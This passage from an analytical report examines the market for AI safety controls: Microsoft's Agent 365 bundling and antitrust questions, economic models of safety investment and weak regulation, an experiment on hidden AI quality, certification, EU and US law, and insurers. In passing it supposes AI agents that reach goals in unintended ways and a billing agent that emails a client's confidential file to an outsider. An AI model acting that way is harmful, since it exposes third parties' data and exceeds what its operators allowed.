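| Amazon | Request logging on Bedrock, off by default, with storage at the customer's expense | Guardrails, priced by use |
| Google | Filtering of the first two million tokens a month with Model Armor | Further filtering, priced by use |
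| OpenAI | Monitoring of tool use on Astra, free moderation for developers | Compliance logs, in ChatGPT Enterprise |
| Anthropic | Transcripts of agents it hosts for developers, limits on connections in Claude Team | Compliance API and inference hooks, in Claude Enterprise |
| Salesforce | Checks for toxic language in its Agentforce agents | Detailed event monitoring and encryption, in its Shield add-on |

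The table shows selected controls, and the products differ too much for a ranking. But none of the five includes everything.

Microsoft's pricing is unusual because it charges per user for software that controls agents. A customer pays $15 for an employee whether that employee runs one agent or 500, even though 500 agents surely produce more activity to monitor. As Microsoft says, a per-user price is familiar and makes budgeting easier. Companies with more employees also pay more, so the price roughly tracks ability to pay.

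Charging by use would be far cheaper for light users. At Bedrock's prices, $15 would pay for filtering about 33,000 exchanges of the length used in the earlier example, or nearly 1,600 each working day in a month. Agent 365 does much more than filter text, so the prices aren't directly comparable, but they show that a per-user price can bear little relation to how much checking a customer needs.

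Each provider's included controls mostly cover its own service. If a company's sales team builds agents in Salesforce and its developers build theirs on Amazon, the company has two consoles and two sets of records. Microsoft's Agent 365 can list agents from both services together. In November Microsoft began giving agents from Google, Salesforce, Anthropic, OpenAI and others their own Entra identities too, so that customers can set rules for them or cut off their access. Syncing agents from other providers into Agent 365 requires a licence, so Microsoft's free inventory is most complete for companies that build their agents with Microsoft.

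A company with a few agents may not need a dedicated product to control them. In *Agent 365 Not Necessarily Required for Agent Governance*, Sanfilippo (2026) points out that many of Microsoft's governance features existed before Agent 365 and are still available outside it. They are spread across several products, and some need their own licences, but they may be enough for light use. Sanfilippo adds that customers can use this knowledge when they negotiate. His separate report, *Agent 365* (2026), found that even Agent 365 can't control or monitor some of what agents do.

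### Independent vendors and the pull of the suite

A company could instead buy its controls from a firm that sells neither the model nor the agents. Entro Security's *Microsoft Agent 365 Pushes AI Identity Forward* argues that agents run across so many clouds and applications that governing one environment solves only part of the problem. Entro has an interest in saying this because it sells a product that covers several environments. Microsoft has since added connections to rival platforms, which weakens the argument, but they are new and vary by platform, so it still partly holds.

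Customers may also value independence itself, because a vendor that doesn't sell agents has no reason to play down their faults. But many such vendors are small, and larger security companies have been buying them. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and SentinelOne bought Prompt Security. All three acquired companies make products that protect AI systems. The buyers aren't major sellers of AI models, so their customers still get some independence from the AI provider, but the buyers may bundle the acquired products with their own.

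Microsoft's prices make it hard for a vendor that sells only agent controls to compete. Suppose a company already has E5 and Copilot and values an independent product at $18 per user per month and Agent 365 at $14. The independent vendor charges $14. If Microsoft sold Agent 365 only as a $15 add-on, the company would choose the independent product and come out $4 ahead. But it can get Agent 365 by moving to E7 for $9 more, which leaves it $5 ahead even if it puts no value on the Entra Suite. The vendor would have to cut its price below $13 to win the sale, even though the company values the vendor's product more than Agent 365 and the vendor's list price is already lower.

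The customer is better off with this deal in the short run, which is the usual defence of bundles. The customer is harmed later if specialists leave the market and Microsoft then has less reason to improve its controls or keep them cheap.

Switching gets harder once a company has set up its agents. Agent 365 ties each agent's permissions and risk score to an identity in Entra. A company that left would have to recreate these in another system, probably while the agents were still working. Miller compares Entra to Active Directory, Microsoft's older system for managing staff accounts, which made Windows hard to leave. On this view, giving every customer free agent identities is a useful safety measure and also a good way to get them started with Entra. Similarly, many federal agencies that received free security upgrades from Microsoft paid to keep them when the trial ended.

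Kirkpatrick and Shimmin (2026), in *Microsoft Agent 365 Turns Shadow AI Into a Governed Asset Class*, see the launch as a sign that Microsoft wants to own the governance layer for companies' agents, wherever those agents run. Microsoft reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May. That number is a poor measure of sales because the registry is free.

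Microsoft's bundles have already drawn the attention of competition authorities. In 2020 the messaging company Slack complained to the European Commission that Microsoft tied Teams to its office suites. In 2025 the Commission accepted Microsoft's commitment to offer suites without Teams at a lower price, and the plan comparison lists E3, E5 and E7 as available without Teams. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024. News reports said it would examine how Microsoft bundles office and security software with its cloud services. Both cases began before Agent 365 existed, and opening an investigation does not mean that Microsoft broke the law.

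In *Cascade Health Solutions v. PeaceHealth* (2008), an American appeals court set out a test for bundled discounts that fits E7. A court subtracts the whole discount from the price of the product that faces competition and asks whether the result is below the seller's cost of supplying that product. Agent 365's price is $15 and the E7 discount is also $15, so the result is zero. Supplying Agent 365 must cost Microsoft something, so E7 would seem to fail the test.

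But that wouldn't settle a lawsuit. If competitors could match both Agent 365 and the Entra Suite, the test would compare the remaining $9 with the cost of supplying both, and Microsoft might pass. The test also uses the prices customers pay, which may differ from list prices. A rival would still have to show that Microsoft has enough power over one product in the bundle to harm competition in another. That may be easier to show for its office software than for Copilot, which Miller says has had limited appeal so far.

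### Does Microsoft profit from the risk?

One reading of Agent 365 is that Microsoft charges customers to solve a problem it creates. It sells Copilot and the tools for building agents, then tells Copilot customers that they need Agent 365 for full protection. Its security chief, Hayete Gallot, argued in October that companies can't trust frontier models, whoever builds them, and should manage agents as they manage insiders, according to Digital Matters. Her colleague Nadim Abdo added in a post the same day that agents aren't inherently malicious but can reach a goal in ways nobody intended.

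Gallot may well be right about the risk, even though her employer makes money from the fear of it. Microsoft has little reason to make its agents more dangerous. Copilot costs twice as much as Agent 365, so Microsoft would probably lose more from a scandal that scared customers away from Copilot than it would gain from extra sales of controls. Many of the agents that Agent 365 monitors come from other companies, and Microsoft has little control over how those behave.

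Even if no one at Microsoft wants an accident, the company may be tempted to leave useful protections out of the basic subscription. If every customer could limit an agent's tools or stop it from sending out confidential files, fewer would need a separate licence. This would be ordinary versioning, in which a company sells a cheaper product with fewer features.

The opposite reading is that paid controls fund work that wouldn't otherwise happen. Connecting Agent 365 to a dozen rival platforms takes engineering effort, and the connections need repair whenever a platform changes. Microsoft would have little reason to do that for free. By October it had also raised the number of agent types it can find on Windows computers from 25 to 60, including rivals' coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Threat detection also needs people to keep up with new attacks.

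The funding argument is weaker for features that already existed. Miller describes Agent 365 as a set of features from Entra, Purview and Defender rather than a separate service. Extending an existing access rule from employees to agents takes some work, but probably much less than building a new product. Outsiders can't see how much of the $15 pays for development and how much is profit, so they can't tell from the price alone which reading is more accurate.

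The two readings are compatible, because the same licence covers both expensive and simple features. Charging is easiest to justify for continuous monitoring and connections to other companies' platforms, which keep costing money after launch, and hardest to justify for basic limits on what an agent can do. A limit that stopped the billing agent from emailing anyone outside an approved list would also have protected the client whose record leaked, and that client had no say in whether the company bought the licence.

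## Models and experiments on the market for AI safety, 2025 and 2026

Prices such as Agent 365's reveal little about a company's incentives to make AI safer. A few researchers have begun to study those incentives more directly, mostly with mathematical models and in one case with an experiment. They ask how much a company will spend on safety when it can't sell the safety separately, and what buyers do when they can't see how good a product is. None of them models a plan table like Anthropic's.

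### One provider, several competing clients

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can reduce this risk by training the chatbot further on its own data or by paying the provider for a model that makes fewer such mistakes.

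The game has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety training.
2. It bargains with each client separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add.
4. The clients decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

In the basic version, only the clients pay for accidents. The provider faces no lawsuits or bad press, so it gains from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model. This version is therefore a useful test of whether higher fees alone would lead a provider to invest in any safety, without the reputational risk that seems to explain most of the free safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic.

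A client's cost for each unit it sells is:

```
cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β
```

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents before anyone adds safety training. The client's safety data is k, and the provider's is n, which counts the model's starting level of safety as 1. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents fall as data grows. Gordon and Loeb used a curve of the same shape for security breaches.

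The transfer exponent ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data suits a particular client. If ρ is 0.5, 100 units of the provider's data are worth only 10 of the client's own, but the provider's data helps every client at once.

Each client aims for a certain level of safety and makes up whatever the provider hasn't supplied:

```
client's target           T = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))
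client's own investment   k = T − n^ρ   (zero if the provider has already reached T)
```

λ is the price of a unit of the client's data, and A is the profit the client gains when its cost per unit falls by a dollar. If the provider does less, the clients do more, and the total stays at T.

### Why clients may invest too much

Suppose five clients sell products that are halfway between unrelated and identical. In Tsoy's formulas, when one client cuts its costs enough to gain $3.50 in profit, each of its four rivals loses 50 cents because customers switch. The industry gains only $1.50 in total, but the client bases its decision on the $3.50. When β is 1, the client's safety target is about 53% higher than the target that would maximise the industry's total profit.

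That is too much for the industry but not necessarily for the public, because the clients' customers benefit from lower prices. If the customers' gains are included, the best target in this example is about 3.5% higher than the one the clients choose. With eight or more clients, or with much more similar products, the clients would choose a target that is too high for the public as well.

Neither benchmark includes uncompensated harm to customers. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix and finds that counting it can justify either more or less safety training. Training prevents accidents, but it also makes the product cheaper to supply, so the clients sell more of it, which creates more chances for accidents. If training can remove most of the harm, it prevents more harm than the extra sales add.

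This suggests that companies in competitive industries may be eager to buy filters and other protections, even when as a group they would prefer to spend less. It applies only to protections that lower the buyer's own costs. A travel agency has no similar reason to pay for a safeguard that benefits only strangers.

### Why the provider may invest too little

The provider's investment lowers every client's costs, but it bargains over the fee after it has spent the money. If its bargaining power is 0.5, it recovers half of what it saves the clients. When clients pay a flat subscription and also invest in safety themselves, the formulas are:

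```
provider's choice      n = (m × φ × ρ × λ / λp)^(1/(1−ρ))
coordinated optimum    n = (m × ρ × λ / λp)^(1/(1−ρ))
```

The number of clients is m, the provider's bargaining power is φ, and the price of a unit of its data is λp. The formulas differ only in φ. If bargaining power and the transfer exponent are both 0.5, the provider invests a quarter (0.5 squared) of the coordinated optimum.

Suppose there are twenty clients, each unit of data costs $1, and each client's target is 20 units. If everyone coordinated, the provider would collect 100 units, which would count as 10 toward each client's target, and each client would add 10 more. Acting alone, the provider would collect 25 units, which would count as 5, and each client would add 15. Going from 25 to 100 units would cost the provider $75 and save the clients $100 in total, but the provider would receive only $50 more in fees.

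Every client reaches 20 in both cases, so the finished products are equally safe, but the total bill rises from $299 to $324 because twenty clients each do work that the provider could have done once. (The first unit is free because it represents the model's starting level.) The clients would gain as a group by paying for the extra training, but none of them wants to pay for something that nineteen others will also use.

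The provider's decision affects actual safety when its training is so cheap, or its clients so numerous, that the clients stop investing altogether. The provider may then invest more than is best for industry profit. It still recovers only half of the clients' savings, but those savings are worth more to each client than to the industry as a whole, because they help the client take business from rivals. With the five clients in the earlier example, a flat fee and the same exponents, the provider would invest about 11% too much.

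A fee per token raises the cost of every sale, so clients sell less. In the five-client example, a client loses about $1.17 in profit for every $1 it pays the provider this way. When clients also invest, the provider would invest about 18% of the coordinated optimum, compared with 25% under a flat subscription. This slightly favours seat prices over the usage charges that Anthropic adds to Claude Enterprise, but real contracts mix the two and Tsoy doesn't estimate the effect from data.

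Higher fines for accidents raise the clients' safety target, but as long as the clients are investing, they do all the extra work and the provider's investment stays the same. Moving part of the existing liability to the provider does not help either, because if the provider and client can agree on the client's safety work in their contract, the provider raises its fee to cover its share.

These results apply much better to refusal training than to audit logs. In Tsoy's analysis, the provider trains one model for all its clients and can't leave safety out of a cheaper plan, so the analysis can't show whether the provider would rather include safety or sell it separately. It also covers only everyday errors that fall smoothly as training data grows, not the catastrophic harm that weapons classifiers are meant to prevent.

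Tsoy's main model has only one provider. In an appendix, Tsoy argues that more providers would lower fees without changing safety investment if clients find it costly to switch. This argument may hold for improvements that clients want, but it is less convincing for protections they dislike, because extra safety training never makes the product less useful in this model.

### When a weak rule backfires

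Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a minimum safety standard can make a product less safe. In their analysis, one provider supplies an AI model and one specialist company adapts it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product, and each further improvement costs more than the last.

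In the simplest example, with an even split of revenue, the provider raises safety from 0 to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each earns 0.1875. Now suppose the law requires the specialist, but not the provider, to reach 0.49.

This lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49, even though the product was already safer than required. The specialist now has to reach 0.49 from wherever the provider stops, so the provider can leave all the work to the specialist and still collect half the revenue, or 0.245. The specialist is left with about 0.005, which is barely better than giving up.

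That drop is tiny, but weaker standards reduce safety more. If the two companies split the revenue evenly, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 cuts it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, some weak standard lowers safety under any revenue split that gives both companies a share.

Requiring both companies to invest works much better. If the provider has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each company wanted the other to do more, but neither could rely on the other's promise. This may help explain why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation.

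Tsoy doesn't find this backfiring effect, largely because the clients in the two models respond differently when a provider invests less. Without a rule, Laufer's specialist adds 0.25 whatever level it starts from, so a provider that invests less ends up with a share in a worse product. The rule forces the specialist to make up the shortfall, and the provider takes advantage by investing less. Tsoy's clients make up the shortfall even without a rule, so a standard below their target changes nothing.

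Tsoy's assumption seems closer to how developers buy filters, since a developer whose model rarely misbehaves probably needs fewer of them. Laufer's assumption may fit a small firm whose only engineer will spend the same few weeks on safety either way.

Laufer's result suggests that a rule aimed only at the companies that use AI could encourage providers to drop protections they used to include. The 2021 order that federal agencies keep better logs had a similar weakness, since it required nothing of Microsoft. Providers could then sell the dropped protections back to clients that now need them, but Laufer's model doesn't include safety as a paid add-on, so it doesn't show that they would.

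### Newcomers with looser standards

Some protections make a product worse for paying customers, for example by causing it to refuse harmless requests. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models competition when safety and usefulness conflict in this way. In the model, each company chooses what share of its training examples to label with the most useful answer and what share with the safest. An established company must meet a stricter safety standard than a newcomer, because the public and regulators watch it more closely.

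The newcomer can devote more of its examples to usefulness, so it needs less data to match the established company's performance. Jagadeesan and colleagues illustrate this with a figure from research on how language models improve with data. Over a middle range, if the established company's dataset grows tenfold, the newcomer's has to grow only about 5.6 times. Past a certain point, the safety standard limits the established company's performance, so the newcomer needs no more data to compete, even if the established company's dataset is infinite.

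This works even if the newcomer has to meet a standard, as long as that standard is looser than the one for the largest companies. The closer the two standards are, the more data the newcomer needs. Strict rules for the largest companies may therefore increase competition, but the competitors win customers partly by being less safe. The paper warns of a "race to the bottom for safety".

This is a reason to expect that providers will struggle to keep any safeguard customers dislike, even one that costs almost nothing to provide. For example, Anthropic recently relaxed its 30-day retention rule, soon after introducing it, under competition from OpenAI. OpenAI is an established company, but it created the same kind of pressure a newcomer would. Audit logs don't have this problem because they don't make the model's answers worse.

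The model has no prices, and every user picks whichever AI system performs best. It therefore leaves out customers to whom a provider might sell safety as a premium feature, such as a bank that would pay more for a safer system. It also doesn't cover whether the newcomer survives, or whether it faces the stricter standard once it has grown.

### An experiment with hidden quality

Tsoy assumes that clients know exactly how much each unit of training reduces their accidents, but most real buyers don't, which is the problem Akerlof described. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose among AI systems when they can't see which are good. They call their results the first experimental evidence on the subject.

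In one experiment, 330 people recruited online each made thirty decisions. Ten were about whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right 15% of the time. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents.

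Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Some groups saw only the systems' names, and others also saw an accuracy score. By design, a third of the lemons scored as well as the good systems. One more group, with nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the good one every time.

The table shows what a high accuracy score was worth. The first three columns follow from the design, and the last comes from the results:

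| Lemons among ten systems | Good systems among those with a high score | Chance that a high-scoring system is right | Extra correct answers per ten decisions when people saw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 34% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

Earlier studies had found that people get 50% to 60% of such questions right by themselves. Choosing a high-scoring system was therefore a good idea when three or six of the ten systems were lemons, but a bad one when nine were, because even the high-scoring systems were then wrong about two times in three. With nine lemons, people in the groups with no information or only scores still handed over about a third of their decisions.

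The scores helped people avoid low-quality AI systems but didn't make them use AI more often. If this holds outside the experiment, an honest label might mostly move customers from bad sellers to good ones without bringing many new customers into the market.

Full information helped much more, adding about three correct answers in ten compared with no information. Even so, participants used the good system for only 57.7% of decisions, which cost each of them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of thirty. Proof of quality may therefore not be enough to persuade customers to buy a better system. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons for not using it more, though they didn't test them.

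The experiment provides good evidence about how people use labels, but little about what they would pay for them. Prices and sellers were fixed, so good systems could not leave the market and sellers could not charge more for proven quality. The participants were also individuals playing for small sums, while a company buying Claude Enterprise may have a department to compare products.

Quality in this experiment meant accuracy and good training data, not safety. Participants found out after every decision whether the answer was right, but their estimates of the number of lemons still didn't improve much over thirty rounds. Buyers would presumably learn even less about safety, since some safety failures go unnoticed.

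### Would AI certificates be any better?

Participants in the experiment knew how often the scores were misleading. Buyers of real products have to guess how much a certificate is worth, and the website seals that Anderson and Moore described are a discouraging precedent. Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, compared more than 500,000 popular websites, using safety ratings from a service called SiteAdvisor. Of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. (Anderson and Moore give higher figures, but the pattern is the same.)

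Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His result also held after he controlled for the sites' popularity and, roughly, their type. TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, saying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Neither point really answers him. A certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still approve a worse than average group if enough bad sites apply. TRUSTe could more fairly have objected that its seal covered privacy practices, which a general safety rating may not measure well, although few visitors would have made that distinction.

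The strictness of a seal's requirements makes a difference. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications*, found that BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat tougher requirements, had a small positive value.

An invented example shows how strict a certifier of AI products would have to be. Suppose there are 1,000 sound products and 50 dangerous ones. Applications for a safety certificate come from 10% of the sound products (100) and 30% of the dangerous ones (15), whose makers have more to gain from looking safe. If all 115 applicants pass, 13% of certified products are dangerous, compared with under 4% of the others. The certifier has to reject ten of the fifteen dangerous applicants just to make certified products no more likely to be dangerous than the others, and more than ten before buyers should pay extra for a certified product.

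A mandatory check avoids this problem, because bad companies can't be keener than good ones to volunteer. Six large AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, which comes close to a mandatory check for those six. But each can still look for the auditor that asks the fewest questions, as vendors did under the Common Criteria. The many smaller companies that build products on the six companies' models can still choose whether to seek a certificate.

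Edelman's study would be hard to repeat for AI because there is no public record of failures to use in place of SiteAdvisor's ratings. Until there is one, buyers can't easily tell a strict AI certificate from a lax one, so a certifier that rejects most of its dangerous applicants will struggle to charge more than one that approves them.

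## Laws, public buyers and insurers, 2024 to December 2026

None of the main European or American laws on AI and software security clearly requires an AI company to include an audit log in its cheapest plan at no extra charge. Some require logs but don't mention the price. Others govern how developers test and guard their own models, which may prevent accidents but doesn't give customers logs to search after one.

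| | Must customers get logs or similar controls? | Who has to comply? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, where the product's risks call for them | Makers of software and devices | Only security updates must be free |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, logs | The system's provider and the organisation using it | Not stated |
| California and New York frontier-AI laws | No | Large developers | Developers, for their own compliance |
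| White House Accord | No | The six companies that signed | The companies |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Not directly | Developers of advanced models | Developers, for some of the harm their models do |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, new products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. If the risks warrant it, a product must also control who gets access and record relevant activity, such as someone opening or changing data. Users must be able to opt out of the recording. Fines for makers can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

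This logging duty comes close to banning versions with no log, because it applies to every product a company sells, not only its best one. But the Act's list of requirements sets no minimum period for keeping the records and doesn't require that a customer's administrator be able to search or export them. A maker could probably comply with a short, basic log and charge for a longer one, much as Microsoft does with email.

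The list uses the words "free of charge" only for security updates, and a maker and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Because lawmakers explicitly ruled out a charge for updates, a court would probably hesitate to read the same rule into the clause on logging.

It is also unclear how far the Act reaches online AI services. It covers a program and any remote processing the program needs to work, if the maker is responsible for designing that processing. One of the Act's examples is a phone app that depends on its maker's API. The ChatGPT and Claude phone apps need their makers' servers to work, so those servers are probably covered. A firm that uses the same service only in a web browser may have no "product" under the Act. The Act leaves software as a service to the NIS 2 directive, which mostly covers how cloud companies and other important organisations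 manage their own security.

Even for the apps, the Act covers remote processing only as far as the product needs it, and a phone app can work without an administrator's log. The European Commission published guidance on 27 July 2026, according to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?*, and the law firm Noerr lists online software among the topics the guidance covers. The guidance isn't binding, though. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, as Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* points out.

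A product on sale before the 2027 date is exempt from these requirements until its maker substantially modifies it. An AI service may not stay exempt for long, because its model changes often.

### Logs for high-risk AI systems

The EU AI Act is more specific about logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement, and AI built into some regulated products. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, including events that help identify risks. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

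Suppose a lender uses a credit-scoring service that runs entirely on the provider's machines. The provider can't sell the lender a version that records no logs, and must explain, where relevant, how to collect and interpret them. But these articles don't stop the provider from charging for a convenient way to do so. If only the provider controls the logs, the lender may meet its own duty without holding a copy, and then find after a disputed decision that a copy costs extra.

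General-purpose services are a harder case because customers can put them to high-risk uses. Claude's Team plan is not a high-risk system in itself, but a ten-person recruitment agency might start using it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose like this can become the provider of a high-risk system, with the provider's duties. The agency would then need records that the Team plan doesn't supply. It could build its own tool on the API, where it can log everything, or move to Enterprise. The original provider generally has to help such a company, unless that provider has clearly ruled out high-risk use.

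Even the expensive plans include logs that fall short of the six-month minimum. Claude Enterprise's audit-log export covers 180 days, a few days too few, though its compliance API keeps events for much longer. OpenAI's 30-day logs cover only about a sixth of the period.

None of these duties applies yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU postponed them in a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards that would turn the legal requirements into working procedures.

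### What public buyers can demand

A government can ask for more as a customer than as a lawmaker. The Cyber Resilience Act bars EU countries from adding their own security requirements for the sale of products on matters it covers, so France couldn't simply order every software maker to include six months of free logs, but it could demand them in its own contracts. Clifford Chance's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) notes that such extra requirements must be necessary and proportionate, and gives defence and national security as examples. Private buyers can also set stricter terms if they are big enough for the seller to agree.

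American purchasing rules already name some of the features that AI companies reserve for large customers. In August 2025 FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, began prioritising AI chat services with features for large organisations, including single sign-on, SCIM and role-based access. Of these three, the cheaper ChatGPT Business and Claude Team plans fully support only single sign-on. The policy therefore gave agencies a reason to choose the enterprise or government editions without giving providers a reason to improve the cheaper plans.

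Purchasing rules also tend not to address price. Model contract clauses for European public bodies that buy AI, updated in March 2025, cover record-keeping for high-risk systems but leave payment to the rest of the contract. A White House memorandum of April 2025 directs American agencies to avoid being locked in to one vendor and to seek transparent pricing. Transparent pricing would help an agency see what it pays for logs but would not necessarily keep the price low.

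Small public bodies, such as a village council with twelve staff, gain the least because they have to accept the plan listed on the provider's website. A national government can negotiate, as the US government did with Microsoft.

### How a duty on buyers can raise the price

A law that requires customers to keep logs but doesn't set the price can make it more profitable for providers to leave logs out of the basic version. In the earlier hypothetical price list, the twenty large firms value the logged version at $70 but pay only $60, because they could switch to the $20 basic version. The law would remove that option, so the provider could charge them more.

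If a law requires the large firms to keep logs, they can no longer switch, so the seller can charge them the full $70. The seller's monthly profit rises from $2,780 to $2,980, although it supplies the same as before. Charging extra for logs now earns it $680 a month more than giving them to everyone, up from $480.

A small firm covered by the same law would be even worse off. It values the logged service at $24 but would have to pay $70 or give it up. In practice, many such firms would pay because a regulated client depends on the service, and the seller would gain customers for its more expensive plan. The 2021 order requiring American agencies to keep better logs had a somewhat similar effect.

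Competition limits the damage, because a seller can't charge an extra $50 for logs if a rival sells them for $5 a month or the firm can build its own application through an API. A law can also avoid the problem by putting the duty on the seller, as the Cyber Resilience Act partly does, or by limiting the charge to the cost of supply. But a seller that must include logs in every version may withhold another feature instead, or drop the cheap version.

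### What American rules ask of developers

American lawmakers have mostly focused on what happens inside AI companies. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that stressed liability, state proposals shifted towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on such published safety frameworks.

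The state laws set a very high threshold for harm. In California, a catastrophic risk means more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the state laws also require the harm to come from a single incident. A billing agent that emails a client's file to the wrong person falls far below this threshold, as would ten thousand such agents at ten thousand firms.

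The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is more demanding but has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls should, among other things, stop models from breaking into other people's systems, which would benefit customers on every plan, including free ones. But the developer owns the monitoring records, and the Accord doesn't entitle customers to see them.

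The companies committed to hiring the auditors by the end of December and setting minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by the January date. The companies can decide much of what "minimum internal standards" means, whereas the carmakers' pledge on automatic braking at least included a number that outsiders could check.

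*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress on advanced AI models. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on independent evaluators and set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

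The draft SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator require "meaningful human oversight", which in context means people supervising the development of new models, particularly when AI does the research. This has little to do with whether an accountancy firm can supervise its billing agent, and an AI provider could comply fully while offering audit logs only on its Enterprise plan.

### What liability would change

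The liability clause is the part of the SAFE AI Act most likely to affect what each pricing plan includes, although it doesn't mention plans. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model used by an accountancy firm sent a client's file to the wrong inbox, the client would be a third party, so the provider might have to pay for a loss that it can now leave to the firm.

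In the invented price list, the provider includes logs for everyone if each customer without them costs it more than $6 a month. Suppose such a customer has a one in 1,000 chance each month of an accident that harms an outsider, and a log would cut the average payout by $5,000 because the victim would hear about the accident sooner. The lack of a log then costs the provider $5 a month, so the price list stays the same. If a log would instead cut the payout by $8,000, the lack of one costs $8 a month, and the provider includes logs for everyone.

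Laws can also work against each other. If large firms must keep logs by law, the provider earns more by withholding logs from small firms. It would then supply them to small firms only if the cost of a missing log exceeded $8.50, so the $8 of liability would no longer be enough.

This calculation counts only the money a log saves the provider, but a log is also evidence and could be used against it. A provider that has to prove the customer ordered the harmful action will want a good record, but it may be better off without one if the victim has to prove that the model acted on its own. The burden of proof could therefore matter as much as the size of the damages.

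The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume that its product was defective if it refuses. That gives companies a good reason not to hide logs but a weaker reason to create them, because they can't disclose records they never made. Courts can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely, which gives companies more reason to keep records. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, mainly for injury, damaged property and lost private data, so an accountancy firm's corporate client would have to rely on other law.

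Other American bills would widen liability. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would class AI systems as products. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that this bill and another like it would set back American AI and the economy. Broad liability could lead providers to drop small customers or useful features, because a provider earns only a few dollars a month from each seat but could lose thousands in one lawsuit.

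### Insurers

Insurers have begun to limit businesses' cover for mistakes made by AI agents. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Under the broadest, a general business liability policy does not cover injury, property damage and some other claims that arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for some professional and management policies that applies to almost any use of AI.

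An insurance exclusion leaves the loss with the business, which in theory gives it more reason to buy logs. A large company may well do so. But a small firm that couldn't pay a big claim has less to lose, and its victims have no insurer to pay them, so an exclusion can leave more of the harm with them.

Insurers' conditions for coverage are more promising. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, many cyber insurers began to ask whether customers used a second proof of identity at login. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an Illinois manufacturer that had wrongly said it did, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

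A few insurers now do something similar for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, ties cover for AI agents to a standard called AIUC-1, whose requirements include logging the system's activity. Since 2025 Armilla, another specialist, has assessed AI systems and then arranged cover through Lloyd's of London for losses if they perform worse than expected. In both cases the insurer has its own money at stake, so it has more reason than a certifier to reject a bad product.

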